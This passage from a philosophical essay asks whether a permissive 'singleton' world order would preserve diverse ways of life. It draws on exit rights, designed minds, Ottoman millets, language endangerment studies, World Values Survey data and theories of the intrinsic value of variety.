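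It also works badly for experiments that create minds. A singleton could shut down a factory that had become dangerous, and the owners would lose some money. But if an experiment had already produced a billion conscious beings, ending it might mean killing them or changing them against their will. The singleton might by then have no decent way to intervene, so it has a reason to examine such experiments before they begin.

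### Exit for beings who never want to leave

All three designs allow communities to be harsh because their members can leave. Kukathas requires very little for someone to have this right to leave. Baccarini and Perhat discuss his example of Fatima, a village wife and mother who doesn't want to live anywhere else. Kukathas considers her free because she could leave if she wanted to, even if she doesn't know that she could.

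Baccarini and Perhat respond with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but doesn't know that other communities exist. Even if she found out, the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived it, she would lack the skills to live decently among strangers. They conclude that nobody should stop members from acquiring the capabilities they would need elsewhere, and that a free society has a duty to support those capabilities. Norton agrees with Kukathas that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal groups, but he too insists on education for everyone and some other source of sustenance for those who leave.

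People who leave a community also need somewhere to go. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a private association that ostracises a family, along with any white people who refuse to join in. Its members could maintain an apartheid-like order just by exercising their freedom of association. A capital that admits everyone, like UniGov's, would give the family at least one destination. But Alexander admits on Slate Star Codex that exit rights achieve less than their admirers hope. Many Americans prefer Canada's policies and could move there without much difficulty, but hardly any do, because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are.

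Mark Friedman suggests a less intrusive safeguard for children than Alexander's travelling teachers. In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, he argues that most communities would teach useful skills anyway, because they would need something to trade. Children who weren't adequately educated could sue their parents or the community's leaders when they grew up.

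These remedies help people who want to leave, or who might want to if they knew more, but not a being whose maker designed it never to want to leave. Such a being can take UniGov's class and pass the exam, but it will not use the free ticket or sue, because it has no complaint.

The Christians in Alexander's story have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Human children often turn out differently than their parents expect, and the right of exit relies on this. Alexander expects oppressors to become less harsh once their workers can leave, but employers would face no such pressure from workers they had designed to stay.

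Nozick noticed the problem in his imaginary worlds. Someone might imagine a world full of slaves who wanted above all to live in that world, and who would therefore never leave, whatever other worlds offered them. Nozick therefore forbids the creator to describe a world in a way that logically implies that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that the creator knows will cause them to want this, for example through conditioning.

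He notes that we can't create all the people we want to exist, so he had little need for this rule outside the fantasy. A community that could copy and edit minds would come much closer, and the rule would make sense there in real life. But a strict version would forbid too much. For example, parents who raise a child in their faith hope and expect that the child will want to stay in it. Nobody chooses their first desires either, and people don't complain that evolution made them want to eat.

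A narrower rule would let communities shape what their members want but forbid them to remove a member's ability to change its mind. Kukathas would probably resist even this rule. Norton reports that Kukathas thinks a contented Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, may have an interest in being insulated from challenges to his worldview. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* says that liberals who put toleration first tend to see nothing for the state to correct as long as people can leave, while liberals who put autonomy first would have the state intervene to defend members' rights. Designed minds are a problem for the toleration-first view, because their makers can leave them able to exit but remove their desire to do so.

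Bostrom suggests that people who alter themselves could be protected by what he calls a safety pact. They would empower agents they trust, perhaps including copies of themselves, to reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand. But a newly made mind has no earlier self whose wishes these agents could defend, so somebody else would have to decide what would be good for it.

The same difficulty applies to the singleton's own colonists. Someone else gave them a desire to obey the basic law, and they can never want to lose it, so a singleton that forbade its communities to build such minds would be doing what it forbids. It could reply that this desire is narrow, protects other people and leaves colonists free to quit any particular community. That is a fair defence of one exception, but each clause added to the basic law would weaken it.

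### Four applications

Suppose four groups apply to a permissive singleton for charters. Officials check whether each group would threaten other people's resources or harm its members, including any it creates, and whether members could really leave.

| Applicant | Threat to others' resources | Harm to members | Real exit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict religious order | Small | Possible, mainly to children | Only with education and help for leavers | Accept on those conditions |
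| Non-sentient industrial colony | Potentially large | None, if it is truly non-sentient | Nobody to leave | Accept with a limit on expansion |
| Breeders of contented drudges | Potentially large | Disputed | An open door that nobody wants to use | Depends on what counts as harm |
| Owners of suffering minds | Possibly tiny | Severe | None | Refuse |

The religious order bans outside books, keeps silence for most of the day and wants one small valley. Adults who join know what to expect, so the officials need to worry mainly about people born there. Norton would intervene if parents refused medical care for a child, and Alexander would send in a teacher. Some members would see the teacher's visits as an attack on their faith. Baccarini and Perhat admit that people who feel bound by conscience only to preserve a particular way of life could not live entirely by their consciences in a society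 that equips everyone to choose.

The industrial colony consists of machines that own themselves and mine moons. If they lack consciousness, no one inside the colony suffers or wants to leave (whether such machines have claims of their own is a separate matter), and their output might make everyone else richer. The main concern is the colony's growth. If it started with a thousandth of all resources and doubled its holdings every ten years, it would hold everything within a century. The officials would need to fix its territory in the charter and tax its growth. They would also need to check periodically that the machines were still non-sentient, since upgrades might make them sentient.

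The drudges are conscious, love checking invoices and want to do nothing else. Like the asteroid sorters, they are eudaimonic if Bostrom's definition is taken literally. They may multiply quickly, so the officials would have to limit their numbers. Kukathas would presumably regard them as free, as he does Fatima. Nozick's rule for imaginary worlds would exclude them, because the breeder knows they will want to stay.

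The breeder can argue that refusing the charter would benefit no drudge, because no drudges exist yet, but the same is true of refusing to create minds that would suffer. The officials can reply that the drudges' happiness is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for them, since the person who profits from it designed them to be happy. They might compromise by accepting only drudges that can tire of invoices, and by sending outsiders to talk to them occasionally. If the breeder insisted on drudges that could never tire, the officials would have to decide whether such a life harms the one who lives it. Rules that guarantee the freedom and means to leave can't settle that question, so a singleton that hoped to stay neutral about the good life would have to take a side.

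The owners of suffering minds might need only a room full of computers, so they might not threaten anyone's resources. The case against them rests on harm to the minds. To defend the idea that some conditions are bad in any culture, Baccarini and Perhat cite Brian Barry's list of what people have always done to those they hated, which includes inflicting pain and taking away liberty. An ascetic may choose pain, but a mind created to suffer can't have agreed to it beforehand. UniGov's child-rearing laws could easily cover this case. Kukathas would have more trouble, because he leaves children to their groups, and the owners might claim these minds as their children.

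The refusal would be hard to enforce, because any large computer might contain such minds. The singleton would have to inspect what people run on their machines, perhaps including the religious order's. That is far more surveillance than a minimal state would need to prevent invasions, and every community would have to put up with it because of what one might do.

### Kant's despotism and the last place of exile

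In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states, even one always at risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would first destroy the seeds of goodness and then collapse into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion helped keep peoples from merging. His practical remedy was a federation of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members.

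Technology might resolve the administrative part of this objection. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. Colonists who want to obey would keep the law equally faithfully throughout the galaxy. But this makes the rest of Kant's worry more serious, because the despotism he feared would eventually collapse, whereas one with perfectly loyal subjects might never do so. His federation avoids this danger by leaving the states independent, but for the same reason it could not reliably prevent a race to the stars.

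In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Friedman discusses a similar complaint that Kukathas makes against Nozick. Kukathas says a state "will never be merely a framework". Its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, it has to decide how easy leaving should be, and it can use force to reshape society in its own interests. Friedman replies that Nozick was defending an ideal state that people could reach without violating anybody's rights, and that the bad record of actual states doesn't refute an ideal. This reply may answer the complaint against Nozick, but it is little help to Bostrom, whose argument requires an actual institution that can suppress every threat and still behave well for millions of years.

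The German-American philosopher Leo Strauss and the Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who became a French civil servant, disagreed about whether such a state would be desirable. Their dispute grew out of *On Tyranny* (1948), Strauss's study of the ancient Greek writer Xenophon. Kojève thought that human history was a struggle for recognition, which would end in a universal and homogeneous state. This state would include all of humanity and have no classes, and its citizens would recognise one another as equals. They would be satisfied, so they would have no reason to go on fighting.

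Strauss doubted that people in a universal state would be satisfied. He thought that some, with nothing noble left to do, would revolt against the state even without hope of a better one. He also feared for philosophy. Thinkers who offended a tyrant had often been able to flee to another country, but no one could escape a universal tyrant, who could hunt down every unwelcome thought.

A permissive singleton would be universal but not homogeneous, so much of what Strauss disliked about Kojève's state need not apply to it. It might allow both dangerous expeditions and quiet suburbs. A philosopher who annoyed one community could move to another. People who questioned the basic law would still have nowhere to go. If every community descended from Bostrom's colonists, perhaps nobody would be inclined to break that law.

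The dispute also casts doubt on Bostrom's standard for a life worth protecting. In a 1950 letter to Strauss, Kojève wrote that the final state would no longer contain human beings in the historical sense. Its "healthy" automata would be satisfied with sport, art and eroticism, and the "sick" ones would be locked up. Sport, art and sex are on Bostrom's list of things that give life meaning. A singleton could therefore protect every agent Bostrom would call eudaimonic and still produce the world that Strauss dreaded.

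### If the singleton goes bad

Bostrom himself warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. In a divided world, a badly run state may fall behind its competitors or provoke an invasion. Some of its people emigrate, and ideas and inventions arrive from abroad. Its reformers can point to better countries. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever.

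He suggests in passing that a good singleton might maintain different societies and regional diversity to reduce the hazard. If one region stagnated, its people could copy a neighbour or move there. A singleton could therefore have a practical reason to preserve some ways of life that it thought worthless in themselves. But this reason favours ways of life that others could learn from. People could learn more from a religious order that had kept habits of patience everyone else had lost than from a swarm of mining machines.

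The suggestion works better against failures in the regions than against failure by the singleton's rulers. The regions can show bad rulers how to govern better, but they can't make the rulers follow their example. The regions would need some power to resist, such as control over part of the army, and Bostrom's stability requirement would take that power away.

Building diversity into the agency at the top might avoid this. Since a singleton can be a stable alliance, its constitution could require several very different regions to agree before anyone used force or changed the basic law. A tyrant would then have to capture all of them, though the singleton would also respond more slowly to a real emergency. The regions would check one another only if they could still refuse. If every official had the same built-in desire to obey, whoever controlled the law could command them all.

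## Diversity under large unified orders in history and surveys

No singleton has ever existed, so nobody can check how much diversity one would leave. The nearest cases are only partly like a singleton. An empire puts many peoples under one authority, but it has rivals outside its borders. Modern roads, trade and schooling have connected most of humanity without putting anyone in charge. We can use such cases to show that an arrangement is possible and to study how a way of life survives or disappears under pressure, but not to estimate how often a singleton would preserve diversity.

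### Self-government in the Ottoman Empire

Political theorists often cite the Ottoman Empire, whose Muslim rulers governed many Christians and Jews across the Middle East, North Africa and south-eastern Europe. In *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance*, the philosopher Will Kymlicka describes three self-governing communities, or "millets": the Greek Orthodox, the Armenian Orthodox and the Jews, each headed by a patriarch or chief rabbi. The communities ran their own schools and courts, kept their churches and monasteries, and applied their own law to family matters.

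Non-Muslims in the Ottoman Empire paid special taxes in place of military service, wore distinctive dress, needed a licence to build a church and could not try to convert anyone. *Minorities* (2012) describes them as second-class subjects until the reforms of the mid-nineteenth century, but judges the empire more tolerant of religious minorities than the Christian states of its time.

An autocrat can have good reasons to tolerate differences. Michael Walzer argues in *Five Regimes of Toleration* that imperial officials often ruled more evenhandedly than a local prince would have, because they mostly wanted taxes and peace and were equally distant from all the peoples they had conquered. His example is ancient Alexandria, where Greeks, Jews and Egyptians each made up about a third of the city. They seem to have lived together peacefully under the Ptolemies, but there were periods of bloody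 conflict after Roman officials began to favour the Greeks.

This tolerance extended to groups but rarely to individuals. Walzer writes that under the millets everyone had to belong to some community, and members had no rights of conscience or association against their own. Kymlicka calls the system "a federation of theocracies". Muslims and Jews did not try to suppress each other, but heresy and apostasy were crimes for Muslims, and the Christian and Jewish communities also restricted their members' freedom of conscience. A dissenting group could sometimes gain recognition, though a lone doubter could not. In the sixteenth century, for example, the Ottomans gave the Karaites, a Jewish sect, fiscal independence but not the full status of a millet. Walzer says that in empires generally, heretics and intermarried couples fled to the capital, which served them much like the open capital in Alexander's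 archipelago. People without money, or with families to look after, stayed where they were.

Historians have long doubted that the Ottomans had a uniform millet system. Ueno (2025), in *Burying the Millet System*, traces the idea to a theory that Alford Carleton proposed in 1937, and notes that political scientists still cite it. *Millet System*, an encyclopedia article, says that no such system existed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, although local communities had considerable autonomy. Barkey and Gavrilis (2016), in *The Ottoman millet system*, describe ad hoc negotiations with religious leaders. Kymlicka dates official recognition of the three communities from 1456, which now looks much too early for a uniform system.

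Ueno gives the Ottoman government little credit for tolerance. Until the late seventeenth century, it mainly wanted revenue from the churches' networks and did not particularly want to make the clergy more powerful. It then became worried about Catholic missionaries and strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchates in Istanbul, partly to stop their members from converting. From the mid-nineteenth century, it tried to control the clergy because it feared they could give foreign powers a pretext to intervene.

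The middle period gives the most reason to doubt that a singleton would protect both communities and their members. The Ottoman government helped keep the Armenian church intact by making it harder for Armenians to leave it. A singleton that maintained different societies as insurance, as Bostrom suggests, would have a similar motive to support leaders who kept their people from leaving.

Changing course afterwards was also difficult. Kymlicka reports that in 1856 the Ottoman rulers sided with liberal reformers and demanded more democratic constitutions from the non-Muslim millets. Some millets adopted liberal constitutions, but the reformers were a small minority, and the patriarchs kept power.

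### Why languages disappear

Languages provide thousands of cases to study, rather than one like the Ottoman Empire. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues studied 6,511 spoken languages, more than 90% of the world's total, in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021). They rated each language on a seven-level scale of endangerment, which depends heavily on whether children still learn the language. They then looked for the best predictors of endangerment among 51 variables, including the number of speakers, climate, land use and education policy. Related or neighbouring languages may be endangered for the same reasons, so they adjusted for ancestry and location. They selected predictors using part of the data and tested the model on the rest.

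About 37% of the languages were threatened or worse, including those with no native speakers left. The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. The number of native speakers was the strongest predictor, but there are exceptions. Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, are not endangered even though each has only hundreds of speakers, while Domari is endangered despite having more than a quarter of a million.

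Languages were also more endangered where there were more roads, where people spent more years at school, and where neighbouring languages were endangered too. But languages that bordered or overlapped with many others were, on average, less endangered, perhaps because people in such places often speak several languages without giving up their first.

Bromham and colleagues predict that language loss will at least triple within 40 years, to one language a month or more, and that at least 1,500 languages, about 23% of their sample, will no longer be spoken by the end of the century. They base this mostly on speakers' ages, because if no children are learning a language, its last native speaker is already alive. The forecast assumes that nobody intervenes. It also leaves out future declines in languages that children learn reliably today, so it may be too low.

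None of the 51 variables measures how unified or centralised a state is, so the study can't directly test whether political unity caused these losses. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads may expose remote communities to both commerce and central government, but the data can't separate the effects of the two. Income per head and urbanisation did not predict endangerment, which makes economic development in general a less convincing explanation.

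Schooling is more closely connected to politics, because governments often decide which language teachers use. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, treated children's home languages mainly as a bridge to English. But the schooling figures are national averages, and a correlation between countries can't show what happened in a particular classroom. Bromham and colleagues also acknowledge that current statistics won't fully reflect past massacres, or government policies of punishing people for speaking their language and taking children from their parents, so the model may understate the part that hostile states played.

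The evidence points to roads and schools, and markets are a plausible but unproven part of the explanation. Political unity matters to the extent that a central power builds the roads and decides what the schools teach, and a singleton could keep the peace without doing either. But Alexander's central government would send a teacher to every community so that children knew they could leave. If schooling weakens small languages, this safeguard for individuals might slowly dissolve their communities.

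Countries with a policy of supporting minority languages in education did not have lower language endangerment overall, and official status did not reliably protect a language either. Some schools may have lacked the teachers and books to carry out the policy. Language is also only a rough guide to values, since a village can change its language and keep its religion, or the reverse.

### How values can shift together and still diverge

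The World Values Survey measures values more directly. Since 1981, researchers have used it to ask people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) cites it as evidence of a general shift in values as societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge-based work. People move from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values, and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

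MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think this shift is strong evidence of lasting agreement. It may be an accident of which countries industrialised first, or it may suit the present kind of economy and end with it. It may also reflect pressure to conform. Their example is the Mormon Church, where pressure from a larger political order changed what members did and eventually what they believed. The church had endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president received a revelation that it should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

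The survey also contains evidence of divergence. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions on values that appeared in every wave, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. Both the standard deviation of these averages and countries' distance from the global median rose over time. Differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions, most on those about tolerance and obedience.

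| Countries and question | Earlier averages | Later averages | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Hong Kong: is homosexuality justifiable? (0–1) | 0.49 and 0.29 | 0.74 and 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Australia and Pakistan: is divorce justifiable? (0–1) | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.74 and 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Australia and Pakistan: is obedience an important quality in children? | 39% and 32% | 18% and 49% | 7 to 31 points |

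The figures for Canada and Hong Kong run from 2000 to about 2020, and the others compare each country's first and latest surveys. On homosexuality and divorce, all the countries moved in the same direction, but the more permissive country moved further. The average for Canada and Hong Kong rose from 0.39 to 0.59 while the gap between them grew by half. Countries can therefore diverge during a general shift towards self-expression. The shift is not universal, since Pakistanis came to value obedience more. Across Asia and Africa as a whole, support for the most divergent values changed little.

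National values have diverged, but the size of the change is easy to exaggerate. Jackson and Medvedev report that the spread of national averages on homosexuality increased by 141% between the first and last survey waves, but far fewer countries took part in the first. A fairer comparison uses the 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values were further from the global median in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the two later decades did not differ significantly, so divergence seems to have slowed.

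Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, grew more alike. Jackson and Medvedev mention earlier research in which European Union membership was associated with becoming more similar to other members and less similar to Central Asian countries. This is the closest the survey evidence comes to showing an effect of political union. But members also trade heavily with one another, and countries must meet political conditions to join, so shared institutions may not be the cause.

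Since a singleton would have no foreign countries, disagreement within countries may be a better guide to what would happen under one than disagreement between them. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries over four decades. People's values became more alike in some countries and less alike in others, so sharing a government did not reliably bring citizens closer together. However, forty years is a very short time by Bostrom's standards.

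### What people want from the far future

Surveys of people's present values don't measure what they would like to exist in a million years. In published surveys, researchers don't seem to have asked a representative sample whether the far future should contain many different ways of life.

A few surveys come near the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, a web questionnaire linked to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes questions about what a future civilisation should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos and what an ideal society would be like. People who seek out such a questionnaire are unlikely to be typical of humanity. *The long-term future*, an attitude survey of 403 college-educated Americans, found more support for spreading to other solar systems than for having a population of ten billion instead of one billion. Participants first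 read two passages, one of which argued that distant generations matter no less than the present one. A commenter asked why the researchers had not left the passages out, and it is hard to know how much the passages influenced the answers.

In *Who Cares About The Future?*, Hanson describes 24 polls, with 32 options and 2,932 responses, on what people most try to promote or grow with their actions. Deep values ranked second, family eighth and nation tenth. People who work to spread their own deep values may not want a future full of rival ones, but the polls don't establish this. *A new empirical framework to measure beliefs about the future well‐being* covers what people expect from a thousand years of humanity's future, not what they want.

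A useful survey would need separate questions about whether to permit a way of life and whether to spend resources preserving it. It would also need to describe the lives in question, because respondents who like diversity in general might be picturing monks and musicians, and could feel quite differently about joyless workers or a belt of sorted asteroids. Even a large majority would show only what people prefer now, which might change after long reflection.

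### Rivals, missing comparisons and weak rulers

The Ottoman government changed its policy towards the churches because of Catholic missionaries and the threat of foreign intervention. A singleton has no rivals, so it would not have this motive for controlling its communities. But it would also have no need to keep them loyal against an outside enemy.

None of this evidence has a control group. *Minorities* compares the Ottomans favourably with Christian states, but those states differed in religion, size and neighbours as well as in how many peoples they ruled. We cannot observe how the same lands would have developed without an empire. The studies of languages and values cover many more cases, but all of them come from one planet and one period of globalisation.

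All these cases also involve only humans. The three recognised communities under the Ottomans disagreed bitterly about religion, but they all worshipped one God, and their members all had to eat and raise children. Their coexistence is weak evidence about beings that share none of these concerns or that can copy themselves quickly.

The largest difference between the Ottoman Empire and a singleton is in power. An Ottoman official could not inspect every household or give his subjects a built-in desire to obey, so some ways of life may have survived because nobody could reach them. Under a singleton with the enforcement powers Bostrom describes, those ways of life would survive only if the singleton chose to leave them alone. These powers could also help the lone dissenter, because a singleton that demanded freer constitutions, as the Ottomans did in 1856, could make the patriarchs comply.

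## Whether variety is good in itself

A singleton that could preserve or end any way of life would need a reason to keep the ones it had no use for. Bostrom offers a practical one: if one region stagnates, its people can copy a neighbour. This makes variety valuable as a safeguard, which philosophers call extrinsic value. A thing with intrinsic value is valuable "in itself" or "for its own sake", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). If variety has only extrinsic value, a singleton that found a better safeguard could give up variety.

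To tell whether variety also has intrinsic value, we have to compare futures that differ only in variety. Suppose that in one future a trillion people live equally good lives in a thousand communities, each with a very different way of life. The communities never meet, so nobody learns from the others or enjoys their company. In another future, equally long and secure, a trillion people live lives that are just as good but all of one kind. Many people feel the first future is better. Some of them may be imagining visits to the different communities, which the example rules out, but the belief that a good world contains many kinds of things is very old and began for quite different reasons.

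### Plenitude from Plato to Leibniz

Lloyd Strickland, in *Leibniz Reinterpreted*, traces the belief to Plato's *Timaeus*. Plato's creator is good and therefore free of jealousy, so he makes a copy of every Form (the perfect pattern of a type of thing). Later Platonists concluded that a perfect creator would have to make every kind of thing that could exist, a doctrine called plenitude.

Thomas Aquinas gave a clearer argument for the value of variety in *The Diversity among Things in General*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. He writes that God created the world to share and represent his goodness, and that no single creature could represent it adequately. So God made many kinds, and each supplies what another lacks. Some kinds are better than others, but Aquinas thinks a universe with only one grade of goodness would be imperfect, just as an animal would be ruined if every part of it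 had the dignity of an eye.

Aquinas holds that differences in kind matter more than differences in number. In his view, a species of mortal creatures needs many members to last, but one individual is enough if it can't perish. A singleton that followed this reasoning and could keep an upload running forever might therefore consider one asteroid sorter enough.

Aquinas also considers the objection that many worlds would be better than one, because more good things are better than fewer. He replies that nobody aims at number for its own sake, since number has no stopping point. If two worlds were better than one, three would be better still, and so on. But this shows only that a creator who aimed at number could never finish, not that the second world would be worthless. Our descendants would have a stopping point anyway, because they would run out of matter and energy.

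Without God, the argument also no longer explains what all the creatures are for. It still includes the idea that no single life can have every good quality, which Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams later defended on secular grounds.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, writing around 1700, made variety part of the standard for judging whole worlds. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he wrote that God chose the world that is "simplest in hypotheses and richest in phenomena". In the *Monadology*, he described the world as combining the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order. The requirement of order addresses a worry raised by Plotinus, a third-century Platonist, that a universe with everything in it might be a mess, in which animals devour one another and people are always at war. Leibniz thought that the kinds of things formed a single orderly chain without gaps, so he wouldn't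 have been surprised by the discovery of creatures that could pass for either plants or animals.

Leibniz's best-known argument for variety is in the *Theodicy* (1710), where he replies to Pierre Bayle, who thought that a God who loved virtue would have produced it without any vice. Leibniz answered that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one. He pointed out that King Midas was poorer when he had only gold, and that nobody would think it reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil or eat nothing but partridge. Strickland interprets the principle as saying that variety is good in itself, and Leibniz uses it to explain why God made plants and stones as well as minds. Leibniz was sure that God values a man above a lion, but much less sure that God would prefer one man to the whole species of lions.

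The examples are weaker than they look. A second copy of Virgil is useless to someone who already has one, but a thousand copies would be good for a thousand readers. People who live good lives of the same kind are more like the thousand readers. Each of them lives only one life, so the repetition bores nobody, and the last life is as good for the person living it as the first.

### Wholes and their parts

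Someone could accept that point and still think the varied future better, as long as the value of a world can differ from the total value of the lives in it. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that this is possible. He called a whole an organic unity if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that awareness alone and a beautiful object nobody sees each have little value, but that the two together have a great deal.

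Moore's principle allows variety to have intrinsic value but does not imply that it does. A whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and a world of many ways of life could be an unpleasant jumble. Roderick Chisholm, drawing on Franz Brentano, stated the further principle needed to show that variety is good, called *bonum variationis*: other things being equal, it is better to combine two dissimilar goods than two similar ones. For example, hearing a sonata and seeing a painting would be better than hearing two sonatas. This is plausible when one person experiences both goods, but it is harder to apply to people who never meet, because nobody has the combined experience.

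Nozick offered a fuller theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He thought a thing's intrinsic value depends on its degree of organic unity, by which he meant unity in diversity. Other things being equal, a thing has more value if its material is more diverse or more tightly unified. A good painting unites many colours and shapes in one composition, and a good scientific theory explains very different observations with a few laws.

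On Nozick's theory of value, a thousand communities that never meet may be no better than a single way of life, because they are diverse but have almost nothing to unite them. Communities that share a legal order and trade and argue with one another would be better, so the theory suits a permissive singleton quite well. But it doesn't settle how much diversity is worth giving up for a given gain in unity. It also looks incomplete, because an efficient prison system can coordinate guards, architecture, timetables and punishments very tightly without being good.

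### The best life, repeated

The opposing view assumes that the value of each life doesn't depend on what else exists, so the value of a future is the sum of the values of its lives. If some resources support a life that yields less value per unit of resources than another possible life would, moving them to the better kind raises the total. Repeating this step eventually leaves only one kind of life. The best future therefore contains as many copies as possible of the life that yields the most value per unit of resources.

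Anyone who holds a linear view, on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to the best use, has to take seriously a future filled with copies of one thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that, on such a view, one arrangement of resources must be the most efficient, barring an exact tie, which they think unlikely. A perfect future would then contain as many copies of that arrangement as possible. For people who value only pleasure, it would be "hedonium", a word Moorhouse and MacAskill trace to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman.

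On this view, variety could greatly reduce total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such memories are weak evidence about the value of minds that nobody has built. A hypothetical case shows how large the loss could be. If one kind of life yields 1 unit of value per unit of resources and 99 others yield 0.01 each, then 100 units of resources produce 100 units of value if they all go to the best kind, but only 1.99 if they are spread evenly over all hundred kinds.

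However, the best arrangement need not be small or dull. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or something as big as a planet that lasts for an epoch. If Moore is right about wholes, the best planet could contain monks, table-tennis players and asteroid sorters, and owe part of its value to the mixture. The linear view would then recommend many identical copies of that planet, each with a great deal of variety on it.

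The size of the universe raises a further problem for the view that variety is good in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that vast numbers of alien civilisations exist, many of them too far away for us ever to observe. They use this point to criticise moral views that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe, but it applies to variety too. Most kinds of life that our descendants could create may already exist somewhere, and if so, creating them would add almost nothing to the variety of the universe. It seems odd that whether to create the asteroid sorters should depend on what happened in a galaxy that nobody here will ever see.

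One could reply that only variety within the region we can reach matters. Nozick has a reason to say this, since civilisations that can never interact can hardly form a unity. Someone who just likes the idea of a universe full of different things would find it harder to explain why variety outside that region doesn't matter.

### Multiplying happiness by diversity

Moorhouse and MacAskill list a wrong balance between similarity and diversity among the ways a rich and peaceful future might still lose almost all its value. For example, nearly everyone might live the same life, perfected for individual wellbeing. If diversity of life is morally important, the loss could be enormous even if the inhabitants were perfectly content. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take a side on whether it is important.

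In one model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a single flaw can greatly reduce the total. A world of happy, free clones would do badly because it has little diversity, as would a world of very diverse, happy drones that somebody had engineered, because it has little autonomy.

In the numerical version, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. Each factor averages one half, so the product of *N* factors averages (1/2)^*N*. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which includes the essay, gives figures for five factors. The average future has a value of about 0.03, while the value is 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th.

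The figures are correct for five factors. The average is 1/32, or 0.031. The chance that the product exceeds *v* is 1 − *v*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* is −ln *v*. This is about one in a thousand at 0.48 and one in four at 0.034. The essay is slightly inconsistent, because it defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile but the model uses the 99.9th. At the 99.99th percentile, the value is about 0.64, so the average future achieves 5% of the best feasible value instead of 6.5%.

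The number of factors matters more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a near-best future would have to do very well on essentially all thirteen issues they list. With thirteen factors, the average value falls to 1/8,192 and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.027, so the average future achieves less than half a percent of the value of one at that percentile.

If a future of clones scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on diversity, its value is 0.033, just short of the top quarter of futures. This result follows from the choice to multiply the factors, so it isn't evidence for that choice. Multiplying by a factor that can fall to zero implies that a world of identical happy people would be worthless, which is hard to believe. If the diversity factor ranged from 0.8 to 1, complete uniformity would reduce a future's value by only a fifth.

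The factors are probably not independent either, because a society wise enough to get one right would be more likely to get the others right. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times the original figure.

Even a large loss on this scale may leave a wonderful world. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future as barren because it has only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value. He writes that its joy and discovery would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good people have enjoyed so far.

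### Diminishing returns to each kind

A less drastic way to value variety is to assume that each additional life of the same kind adds less value. Suppose a singleton has 100 units of resources, and the value it gets from each kind of life is the square root of the resources it devotes to that kind. If it divides the resources evenly among *k* kinds, each gets 100/*k* units, and the total value is *k* × √(100/*k*) = 10√*k*.

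| Kinds | Resources for each | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The rule captures the feeling that the first community of monks adds more to the world than the thousandth, but it can also make a person's life count for more because their kind is rare. An extra unit adds 0.41 to the total if it goes to a kind that has one unit already, and only 0.05 if it goes to a kind that has a hundred. If each unit keeps one person alive, a singleton that could rescue only one of two people should, under the rule, count the member of the rarer kind about eight times as heavily, even though both lives are equally good. Few people would accept this for human beings, although conservationists accept something similar for rhinoceroses.

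One could avoid this by counting every good life in full and adding a separate bonus for variety. A uniform future would then lose only the bonus. But someone would have to decide how large the bonus should be, and neither Leibniz's library example nor Moore's principle of organic unities gives a way to do that.

### When two kinds are nearly the same

The square-root rule is also easy to game. A singleton could raise its score from 10 to 100 by dividing one kind of life into a hundred groups that differ only in the colour of their hats.

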